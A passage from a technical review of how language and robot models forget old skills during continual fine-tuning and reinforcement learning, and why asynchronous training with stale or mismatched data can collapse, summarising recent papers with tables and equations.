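The failure of Self-SFT is harder to explain. By the lemma, a model's own correct answers are the closest possible target, similar to the oracle labels that worked well on ParityMNIST. Yet when the 1-billion-weight Llama model learned MMLU this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tests, and its KL divergence from the base model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Training evidently moved the model well past the target. A few sampled answers represent the whole distribution poorly, and large updates can make a model fit those answers too closely.

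### Much of the difference may be the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran part of Chen and colleagues' comparison with smaller updates for SFT. Following the original training script, they first gave SFT on the 8-billion-weight model a learning rate of 0.00005, ten times the rate for GRPO. Then they lowered it and reduced the batch size. Each cell shows the gain on the new task, then the change on old ones:

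| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared without any on-policy data. GRPO kept an advantage on the smaller model, but a far less dramatic one.

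This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, because its frontiers included SFT runs with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, the settings that worked for Joshi and colleagues on MMLU with the larger Llama. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile. On the same set of chemistry questions, Joshi and colleagues used SFT to raise a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy by 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 points elsewhere, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues had found substantial losses at that size. Differences in the example answers might explain this, but nobody has tested it.

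Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the data's source more strictly. They trained small student models to match a larger teacher's probabilities at every token, on text written by either the teacher or the student. Who wrote the text made little difference to forgetting. At a low learning rate, average scores on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whereas at a rate five times higher they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

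This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that training on a model's own text always protects its old skills. It fits better with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, in which forgetting depends more on the model's final distribution than on how training reached it. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities regardless of which model writes the text, whereas a reward lets the model settle on the correct answers it was already most likely to give.

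Well-tuned training settings may be harder to find while a model is in use than in a laboratory. Joshi and colleagues compared many finished runs and used tests of old skills to choose among them. They also tried an on-policy form of distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer, and it tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT did. That tolerance would be useful to an operator who can't rerun a deployment with different settings, even if perfectly tuned SFT did equally well.

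### Forgetting within one task

A model trained with reinforcement learning can forget parts of the task it is learning. With GRPO, a problem that the model always solves or always fails produces no update, because every attempt gets the same reward. As the model improves, the set of problems that produce updates changes, even though the dataset stays the same.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tested whether this shifting order does harm. They collected the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained new copies of the original model to imitate them, some in the original order and others in a random order. For a 3-billion-weight Llama model learning to program, performance on each problem ended an average of 12.4 points below its best with the original order and 4.3 points below with the random order. Given 64 attempts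 per problem, the copy trained in the original order solved 71.2% of the problems, and the copy trained in random order solved 77.6%.

An overall score can hide such losses, because gains on other problems outweigh them. A model that trains during use can't mix in data from the future, but it can store its old successes and train on them again. Shen and colleagues found that this reduced forgetting during reinforcement learning too.

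### What remains unexplained

Both groups worked with models of moderate size. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the forgetting law holds for the largest models, and Chen and colleagues stopped at 8 billion weights because they had limited computing resources. Both groups also studied only one new task at a time. Work on sequences of tasks, such as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), has found contrary evidence.

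The law linking KL divergence to forgetting was weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation between the two was 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. When the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights learned Countdown by GRPO, its divergence was 34.9 and it lost 0.9 points on other tasks. When it learned MMLU by Self-SFT, its divergence was 3.0 but it lost 14.0 points. An operator therefore could not safely reuse one task's KL limit on another.

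Shenfeld and colleagues also say they cannot explain how a large shift on the new task disrupts old skills. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers one possible explanation. It examines tokens in the example answer that contradict a confident prediction by the model. Fitting such tokens requires large changes to the weights, and leaving them out of SFT almost eliminated forgetting. A model's own answers rarely contain them, because it mostly samples tokens to which it assigns high probability.

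Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the internals of the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model after training on science questions. They identified the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that the base model relied on for the task. The model still used about 68% of these heads after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skills despite a larger KL divergence. This only partly challenges the law, because they measured the divergence on old tasks instead of the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the two methods had different starting points.

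Shenfeld and colleagues did not study online off-policy methods, which keep collecting new experience but also reuse older data. Iterative-SFT is a partial substitute, but it imitates only successes, whereas GRPO also pushes the model away from failures. A coding agent whose tasks take longer than the time between weight updates would have to learn from both old successes and old failures.

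## What happens when new tasks keep coming

A model that learns from its users has to retain old skills while it learns new ones. In 2026, two research groups used reinforcement learning to train models on several tasks in turn. The models that answered questions about images forgot a good deal, while those that controlled robots forgot almost nothing.

### Five unfamiliar tasks in a row

Mao-Lin Luo and colleagues ran the image experiments because they suspected that earlier tests had understated forgetting. They point out in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that one study used datasets released two to seven years before the model, which may already have learned from similar material. Another study's conclusions were based on a single jigsaw task.

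Luo and colleagues' own benchmark, MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning), uses datasets released between May and October 2025. The model learns five tasks in a fixed order: answering questions about medical images, finding the shortest path through a grid, solving geometry problems, solving jigsaw puzzles and reading financial charts. They picked tasks where the untrained model did badly and gave the correct answers low probability, so it had probably not seen the tasks before.

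The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, and updated all of its weights. The version with 4 billion weights trained for 300 steps on the first task and 600 on each later one, without returning to earlier tasks. The methods included SFT, GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the old and new probabilities of a whole answer instead of each token. The table gives this version's scores in per cent. The last column is its average over 11 outside benchmarks, which was 59.50 before training.

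| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 44.89 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 53.09 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | – |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 50.90 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning still forgot less than those trained with SFT. Between the first two columns, SFT models lost 22.5 points, GSPO models 14.1 and GRPO models 10.9. The comparison is somewhat confounded because the SFT models learned to answer immediately, while the GSPO and GRPO models learned to reason first.

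The worst losses were on the path-finding task. GSPO raised the model's score there from 20.8% to 85.9%. Training on geometry then cut it to 59.6%, and training on jigsaws cut it to 39.9%. Even so, the model's average across the five tasks ended well above its starting level of about 34%.

The model scored lower on the outside benchmarks at the end of training than at the start. Its score on describing features of scientific charts fell from 71.6% to 48.3%, even though it had just been trained on reading charts. Using a larger model didn't help much. With GSPO, the average drop across the five tasks was 14.8 points at 2 billion weights and 13.8 at 8 billion, and the largest model had fewer training steps in which to forget.

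### Measuring drift on the old tasks

GRPO computes the KL penalty on prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that these are the wrong prompts to use, because forgetting is a change in how the model answers prompts from earlier tasks.

When tasks share weights, an update can cause a much larger KL divergence on old prompts than on new ones. For example, suppose a policy has a single weight, which it multiplies by 1 on new prompts and by 5 on old ones before the logistic function turns the result into the probability of an action. If training raises the weight from 0 to 0.4, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.60 on new prompts and to 0.88 on old ones. The KL divergence is then about 0.02 on the new prompts and 0.43 on the old ones, so a penalty computed on the new prompts would barely reflect the change on the old ones.

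Luo and colleagues prove a bound that uses the old prompts instead:

$$|\eta_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{KL}(\tilde\pi,\pi)}$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the model just after it learned the old task, $\pi$ is the current model, and $\eta_{\text{old}}$ is the average reward on the old task. $B$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, and $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average per-token divergence $D_{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi)$, measured on old prompts and on partial answers that $\tilde\pi$ wrote.

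The proof takes three steps. The average rewards of two policies can't differ by more than $B$ times the total variation distance between their distributions over whole answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Finally, that divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, or $H$ times their average.

The bound shows what to measure, but it is very loose for long answers. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of 2,048 tokens, the maximum in MRCL, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only when the divergence is below about 0.00001 per token. Above about 0.001, it doesn't rule out a total loss. An operator therefore couldn't use it as a release check, and computing it would also require the old prompts.

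The results for the ordinary penalty are more favourable than Luo and colleagues suggest when they write that it makes the model learn less without reducing forgetting. In the 4-billion-weight model, GRPO's average loss fell from 10.9 points to 6.5 with the penalty, and the final score was higher. The smallest model also forgot less with the penalty, but it learned so much less that it finished 2 points lower. The penalty seems to reduce both forgetting and learning, and whether this improves the final score depends on the model.

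They also say *RL's Razor* credits KL regularisation for the low forgetting it found, but Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty. The penalty's poor results on MRCL are therefore not evidence against their account. The results for plain GRPO and GSPO are harder to reconcile with it, because both methods also train on the model's own answers without a penalty, and both led to forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their forgetting law from single new tasks, and it may not hold for a sequence of tasks that have little in common.

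### Protecting the weights that matter

If nobody has kept the old prompts, a trainer can instead try to hold still the weights on which the old behaviour depends. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the origin of this approach. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$$

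$\tilde\theta_k$ is the value of weight $k$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_k$ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's output probabilities on the old task. Moving a weight with $F_k=10$ adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving one with $F_k=0.1$ the same distance. For small changes, half the sum approximates the KL divergence on the old task if the effects of different weights don't interact.

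The trainer no longer needs the old data after computing $F_k$, but that computation takes extra passes through the model on that data. The trainer also has to store two more numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance. The approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their old values.

Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), the remedy that Luo and colleagues propose, replaces the importance calculation with something cheaper.

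1. Train on the first task with GSPO as usual. No weights have any protection yet.
2. Compare the weights before and after. In each weight tensor, mark the 2.5% that moved furthest, or 10% in the smallest model.
3. Train on the next task with a penalty on any movement of the marked weights away from their values at the end of the previous task.
4. Mark the weights that moved furthest this time, add them to the protected set, and go on to the next task.

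With $S$ as the protected set, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|$$

The second step relies on the idea that a policy gradient pushes hardest on the weights to which the output probabilities are most sensitive. Under simplifying assumptions, a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to $C_kF_k$, where $C_k$ depends on how noisy the updates are and how consistently the reward pushes that weight in one direction. Movement therefore ranks weights by importance if $C_k$ is similar for all of them. The weaker condition that $C_k$ is large for a good share of the important weights also suffices.

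CPO learned the five tasks about as well as GSPO did and kept far more of them. Luo and colleagues also tested versions that changed one ingredient at a time:

| Method, 4 billion weights | Just after learning | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO, no protection | 70.07 | 55.93 |
| Random weights, absolute penalty | 69.22 | 56.15 |
| Most-moved weights, squared penalty | 69.68 | 57.36 |
| Most-moved weights, absolute penalty (CPO) | 69.73 | 67.32 |

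The choice of weights and the form of the penalty each achieve little alone. A squared penalty pulls very weakly on a weight that has moved slightly, so thousands of small changes can add up. An absolute penalty pulls equally hard on a weight however far it has moved, so most of the protected weights stay almost exactly where they were.

*RL's Razor* found that the amount by which weights changed was a poor predictor of forgetting, but its measures added up the change over the whole network. CPO uses movement only to decide which weights to protect, so the two results need not conflict. The random version protected just as many weights but gained only 0.2 points, which suggests that the choice of weights matters.

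The average on outside benchmarks rose from the untrained model's 59.50 to 64.30. But the score on one benchmark, which uses photographs of everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%, lower than with GSPO. CPO marks for protection only weights that have moved during its own training, so a weight that supports some older ability may have no protection.

The protected set also grows with every task. If each task marked a different 2.5% of the weights, the set would include every weight after 40 tasks. If the sets overlapped only by chance, it would include about 64% of the weights after 40 tasks and 92% after 100. The penalty is an average over the set, so each weight's share of it shrinks as the set grows. Raising $\lambda$ to compensate would increasingly limit the model's ability to learn.

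### Robot models that hardly forget

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *Simple Recipe Works*. They trained vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. All the robots were simulated. Their main model, OpenVLA-OFT, has 7 billion weights. They trained it with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and updated only a LoRA adapter of rank 32.

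The main experiments used three sets of five tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO. The model trained on each task for 5,120 or 10,240 attempts before moving to the next. In the table, "forgetting" is the average drop, in points, in a task's score between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence, so a negative value is an improvement.

| Task set | Success before | Success at the end | Forgetting | Success if trained on all tasks at once |
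|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 85.8 |
| Object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 1.0 | 95.7 |
| Long-horizon | 83.0 | 89.8 | −2.4 | 90.5 |

Success on related tasks that the model never practised also rose, by 3.3 to 5.8 points. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with different lighting, camera positions, robot positions and task orders, and with two other models on two other benchmarks. Forgetting stayed below 2 points each time.

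Methods designed to prevent forgetting mostly hurt performance. With EWC, the model scored only 66.1% on the spatial tasks, although it lost no more than 0.7 points to forgetting. Replaying expert demonstrations gave 80.2%, slightly worse than plain training. When plain training causes almost no forgetting, these methods have little to prevent and can still slow learning.

Hu and colleagues then removed one part of the recipe at a time on the spatial tasks:

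| Version | Success at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, LoRA, reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| Network of 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 |

The last figure for forgetting is misleadingly low because it doesn't count ability lost on a task before training on that task begins. The small network started with 66.8% success and lost most of its ability on later tasks this way.

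To explain the role of size, Hu and colleagues measured how much the new task's gradient falls on weights that are important for pretrained skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. A large network seems able to change in many directions without disturbing its pretrained skills. The comparison is rough, because they divided each model's importance values by its own largest value, so a single weight with an extreme value would make all the others look unimportant.

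Hu and colleagues found that a LoRA adapter of rank 512 changed the weight matrices in about as many independent directions as full training did, yet the model lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. The adapter's total change, measured by the nuclear norm, was about a tenth as large. The researchers suggest that LoRA prevents the changes from being concentrated in a few layers.

The learning rate offers a simpler explanation. The LoRA comparison used the same rate, 0.00002, with and without LoRA, and that may have been too high for training every weight. Luo and colleagues trained whole models at a quarter of that rate, and their models lost a good deal of performance but didn't collapse. Joshi and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting from SFT. Until somebody repeats the LoRA comparison with a rate tuned for each version, it can't establish how much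 of the protection comes from the adapter itself.

### Why the two results differ

One group found forgetting and the other didn't, though both trained on the model's own attempts and got these results without a KL penalty. Their largest models were also about the same size, so none of these factors can explain the disagreement.

The adapter could explain the difference, because Luo and colleagues trained all the weights. In the robot experiments, switching from an adapter to training all the weights increased forgetting from almost none to severe.

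The tasks in some sets also have more in common than those in others. In all five spatial tasks, the model picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place changes. Across the object tasks, it puts five different groceries into the same basket. Practising a later task in either set therefore partly rehearses the earlier ones. Geometry, by contrast, gives a model little practice in finding its way through a grid or writing the answer as a sequence of directions.

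The amount of new learning also differed. Hu and colleagues first tuned their models on demonstrations from the same environments, and they chose tasks on which the models already had some success. Their long-horizon set is more varied, with drawers, mugs and books, but the success rate on it rose by only 6.8 points, so training may not have had to change the model much. By contrast, GSPO raised the path-finding score by 65 points.

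Training on MRCL with a LoRA adapter would distinguish the first explanation from the other two, but neither paper includes that test. For an operator, how closely the tasks are related may matter most. A warehouse robot that learns to handle one more kind of box is in a similar position to Hu and colleagues' models, while a general assistant that gets medical questions in the morning and tax forms in the afternoon is closer to MRCL.

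### Replaying the model's own answers

An operator who has kept some old prompts can mix them into new training. Ordinary replay pairs each prompt with its original correct answer. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces that answer with one from the model itself. After each task, the latest checkpoint answers stored prompts from all earlier tasks. A scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones are added to the training data for the next task, which the model learns through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

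The model already gives these answers high probability, so training on them hardly changes the weights at first. If the new task starts to move the model away from its old behaviour, the loss on these answers rises, and training on them moves the model back.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on TRACE, a sequence of eight language tasks that includes summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points with no replay. Replaying examples equal to 1% of the new task's data reduced the loss to 4.27 points with ordinary replay and 2.29 with on-policy replay. Final accuracy over all eight tasks was 55.0% with no replay, 62.6% with ordinary replay and 65.5% with on-policy replay.

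The advantage depends on the budget. At a 10% budget, on-policy replay still led to less forgetting (0.65 points versus 1.37), but the two methods had nearly the same final accuracy.

The model's own answers also have to be good to be useful for retention. When the researchers replayed its lowest-scoring answers at the 10% budget, the loss grew to 3.47 points, worse than with the original correct answers.

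A live system may not have correct answers to score against. A second version of the method instead ranks answers by how confident the model is in them. It did about as well overall, but on one set of arithmetic problems it scored 59.6%, compared with 67.7% for the version that checked the answers. The model was confident in some wrong solutions, and replay trained it on them again.

Replay requires storing old prompts, computing time to answer them after every task, and usually some way of checking the answers. If the prompts come from users' conversations, the operator may have no right to keep them. Replay also can't directly protect a skill that no stored prompt exercises. With 5,000 training examples per task, a 1% replay limit allows 50 examples to be shared among all earlier tasks, or about seven each when the eighth task arrives. After 1,000 tasks, the same limit would leave most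 tasks with none.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the method only with SFT, so we can't tell from their results how well it would work with reinforcement learning. The principle may still apply, since Shen and colleagues found that training again on old successes reduced forgetting within a single reinforcement learning task.

### Separate adapters on a frozen base

The most direct way to prevent new training from overwriting old weights is to put it in separate weights. Hu and colleagues also tried this, giving each robot task its own adapter, which made forgetting impossible. Success on the spatial tasks was 79.6%, slightly below the 81.2% for a single shared adapter. The robot didn't improve at all on tasks it hadn't practised, because keeping the adapters separate also prevents training on one task from helping with another.

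Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes the same idea at a much larger scale. The Chinese company released the model on 21 July 2026, according to Cheng's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*. The flagship version freezes GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion weights, and adds four LoRA adapters, one each for chat, tool use, coding and generating user interfaces.

For each user message, the chat adapter first chooses which of the four adapters should answer. The chosen adapter writes the reply and then a short summary so the other adapters can follow the conversation later. In Mind Lab's timing test, the three steps took 4.68 seconds on average, with 32% of that time spent on choosing and summarising.

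The design uses far less memory than four separate models would. Each adapter holds about 7.7 billion numbers, so the base and all four adapters come to about 775 billion, whereas four full copies of the base would hold nearly 3 trillion. Memory use still grows with each added adapter, though, and a hundred adapters of this size would take up about as much space as the base.

Freezing the base lets developers remove a bad adapter without touching the others, but the whole system can still lose abilities. Mind Lab acknowledges that behaviour can change when the adapters, the routing or the surrounding software change. If the chat adapter learns something new and starts sending coding questions to the wrong place, users will get worse code even though the coding adapter is intact. The router was correct on 99.1% of 6,448 test requests, but those requests came from the adapters' own training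 data.

Forgetting can also happen inside an adapter. A coding adapter that trains on Python for a month may get worse at Rust. Splitting it into two adapters still leaves room for forgetting within each one, and related skills have to share weights to benefit from each other.

Macaron-V1 provides a structure for continual learning but hasn't yet demonstrated it. Mind Lab wants experience from use to improve the adapters in repeated rounds. The only experiment in its report that isolates part of this loop kept the model frozen and searched for better settings in the surrounding software. Cheng reports that the company also plans to offer customers an adapter that keeps training on their data. Mind Lab has not published a test of whether such an adapter keeps its old skills, and it describes compounding gains from continual learning as an open question.

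### Five tasks and an endless stream

Five tasks are very few for a system that might run for years. On the robot object tasks, forgetting averaged 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.7, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. The four earlier tasks were each followed by 2.5 tasks on average, which makes the loss about 0.4 points per later task. If that loss were real and kept adding up, a skill would lose about 40 points over the next 100 tasks.

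Hu and colleagues ran one sequence of 30 tasks, drawn from all three LIBERO sets, and the model retained its earlier skills well throughout. That makes a steady loss of skills less likely when tasks are closely related. Nobody has run a comparable sequence on tasks as different as those in MRCL. A sequence of five tasks is also too short to show whether the network is gradually losing its ability to learn.

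All these experiments also signal to the trainer when one task ends and the next begins. At that point, CPO updates its protected set and on-policy replay collects its answers. But users of a deployed assistant bring hundreds of kinds of work at once, in proportions that shift from day to day. An operator could update the set or the answers every week, but the weights that moved most in a week may reflect the kinds of work that were popular then.

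Live use is easier than the benchmarks in one respect. MRCL never returns to an earlier task, but users keep making the same kinds of request, which gives the model repeated practice at them. Rarely used skills would get little of this practice, and a replay store filled from recent traffic would probably miss them too.

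## Why frequent updates can make training collapse

A reinforcement learning run can collapse within a few dozen updates, whereas forgetting tends to build up over several tasks. The reward typically climbs for a while, then drops sharply and stays low unless engineers step in. A common cause is a difference between the policy that produced the training data and the policy being trained on it.

Frequent updates widen this gap on long tasks. With new weights every ten minutes, an eight-hour coding job would span 48 updates.

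### Changing the weights in the middle of an answer

In conventional reinforcement learning on language models, the chips generate a batch of answers and then train on it. Some answers are much longer than others, so towards the end of generation most of the chips sit idle while a few long answers finish. Developers can keep the chips busier by generating a bigger batch and splitting it into several updates, but the later updates then learn from answers generated by an out-of-date policy.

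*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by generating and training at the same time on separate chips. After every update, the trainer sends new weights to the generating chips. Unlike Kuaishou's recommenders, PipelineRL switches weights without waiting for running requests to finish, so the weights can change partway through a solution, for example after the model has written 600 tokens.

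1. The generating software pauses briefly and loads the new weights. The 600 tokens stay as they are.
2. The software also keeps its key–value cache. This holds intermediate results for every earlier token, which the model consults when it writes the next one. All 600 entries still come from the old weights.
3. The new weights produce token 601 with the help of the old entries, then add an entry of their own.
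4. More updates may arrive before the answer ends. The finished answer is then the work of several policies, with the oldest at the beginning.
5. A program scores the whole answer and puts it in the queue for training.

Recomputing the cache after each update would remove the old entries but take longer. To test whether this was worthwhile, Piché and colleagues simulated the updates by switching between saved checkpoints roughly every 64 tokens, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The mixed answers stayed close to the newest policy, as measured by KL divergence, and keeping the old cache entries made only a slight difference. Answers written entirely by an old version were consistently further from the newest policy.

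In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights learned to solve mathematics problems on 128 H100 chips. Training lasted 1,000 updates, each using 1,024 answers. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training with 32 updates per batch. Conventional training with 64 updates per batch diverged, so 32 was the fastest stable baseline. The speedup is approximate because Piché and colleagues ran the baseline on fewer chips and partly estimated its speed at full scale. PipelineRL was faster because it generated more answers per second. For a given number of answers, it learned about as much as conventional training with 8 or 16 updates per batch.

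### Correcting for an older policy

The ratio that corrects for data from an older policy is called the importance ratio. For a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the answer, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$.

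$w$ can become very large or very small because it is a product with one factor per token. If every factor is 1.001, the product is 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. If every factor is 0.999, it falls to 0.00005 after 10,000. Real factors lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but independent errors of about 1% per token would still typically change the product by a factor of 2.7 over 10,000 tokens. A few answers with very large $w$ can then dominate an update.

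Most systems therefore apply a separate ratio to each token. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, explains that this works only while the two policies remain close. If each token's ratio is $1+\delta_t$ and every $\delta_t$ is small, the product of the ratios is approximately $1+\sum_t\delta_t$, and token-level training follows the gradient of that sum. With ratios of 1.001, the approximation gives 1.1 after 100 tokens, where the true product is 1.105. After 1,000 tokens it gives 2 instead of 2.7, and after 10,000 it gives 11 instead of 22,000.

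Clipping helps to keep them close. GRPO uses the objective

$$\min\big(\rho_tA,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio for one token, $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, and the answer succeeded. Updates on this batch can raise the probability to 0.12. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token has no further effect. If the answer failed, the pushing stops at 0.08. PipelineRL instead caps the ratio, so that any value above 5 counts as 5 and the token still contributes.

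When the data is very old, many tokens fall outside the usual clipping range, so clipping discards much of what the model could have learned from them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that widening the range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning. It also traced later collapses to tokens that came from below-average answers and were already much less likely under the current policy.

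### How stale can the data be?

The simplest measure of staleness is lag, the number of updates between the version that wrote a token and the version learning from it. Some tokens in PipelineRL had a lag of over 50,000 answers, or about 49 updates, which was more than in any of the conventional runs. But lag doesn't show how far the policy moved during those updates. The effective sample size does so indirectly:

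$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For $N$ records with importance ratios $w_i$, the normalized effective sample size is $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / (N \sum_i w_i^2)$, which equals 1 if all the ratios are the same. If one record in four has a ratio of 5 and the others have 0.5, it is about 0.41, so 1,000 such records are worth about 410 on-policy ones. By this measure, PipelineRL's data was about as good as that of conventional training with 8 updates per batch, despite its longer lag. Only the first tokens of long answers came from much older weights.

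The learning rate determines how much a given lag matters. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights on mathematics problems. They used plain GRPO and refreshed the generating copy every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows how many updates each run made before it collapsed. The counts were the same for both models.

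| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | Refresh every 8 | Refresh every 16 | Refresh every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate, so doubling the interval roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. The time of collapse depends only on the learning rate. With a refresh every 32 updates, cutting the rate from 10 to 1 only delayed the collapse from 32 updates to 320. Some runs improved on both training and test problems before they collapsed, so a run can be unstable even while its reward is rising.

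The times in the table are approximate, because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the generating copy refreshed. The learning-rate boundary is better supported, because at slightly lower rates, from 0.5 to 0.8 on the same scale, the 3-billion-weight model ran for about 1,400 updates without collapsing, even with a refresh every 32 updates. These numbers don't apply directly to other models. Qwen3-8B, trained on different problems, lasted twice as long at the same learning rates.

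Stale data can also lower accuracy without causing a collapse. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), all the algorithms tested ended with lower accuracy when the trainer made 16 updates from each batch instead of 4. Yet 80–95% of the tokens were still effectively on-policy, which suggests that a small minority of tokens can cause most of the loss in accuracy.

### Identical weights, different probabilities

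Data can be off-policy even when the lag is zero. Developers generate answers with software built for speed and compute updates with different software built for training. Given the same weights and text, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The generation software produces tokens one at a time, and the training software processes a finished answer in parallel, so they add up the same numbers in different orders and round at different points.

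The order of addition matters because rounding after each step can change the result. BF16, the usual number format for training, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Suppose a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice, rounding after each addition. Both times it gets 1.003, which rounds back to 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. FP16 also uses 16 bits but has steps of about 0.001 just above 1, so both orders give about 1.0059. Chips usually carry out long sums in higher precision, but they still round the results between layers.

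Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the disagreement over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. They then built a test from 1,460 mathematics problems. A model with 1.5 billion weights already solved each problem in 20–80% of its attempts, so any sound training algorithm should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%.

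With BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping token-level ratios raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only postponed the collapse. Discarding every answer whose overall ratio was too large kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy reached only 95%. With FP16, even the basic policy gradient with importance ratios stayed stable, and accuracy reached 99%. Training in BF16 while serving in a 32-bit format was also stable, but it made generation nearly three times slower.

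Importance ratios also can't fix what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. The trainer improves the policy as the training software computes it, but users get the policy as the serving software computes it. FP16 shrinks this gap as well, but it can't represent numbers above about 66,000, and values in very large models may exceed that.

In the runs that collapsed, the disagreement between the two copies grew before the collapse. Eventually one copy gave some tokens a probability near 1 while the other gave them a probability near 0, even though both had the same weights. An operator could monitor this disagreement as a warning sign without knowing anything about the users' requests.

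### When the copies choose different experts

The problem is worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and different weights then compute the rest of the answer.

Zheng and colleagues separate the two sources of error by splitting the ratio for each token:

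$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

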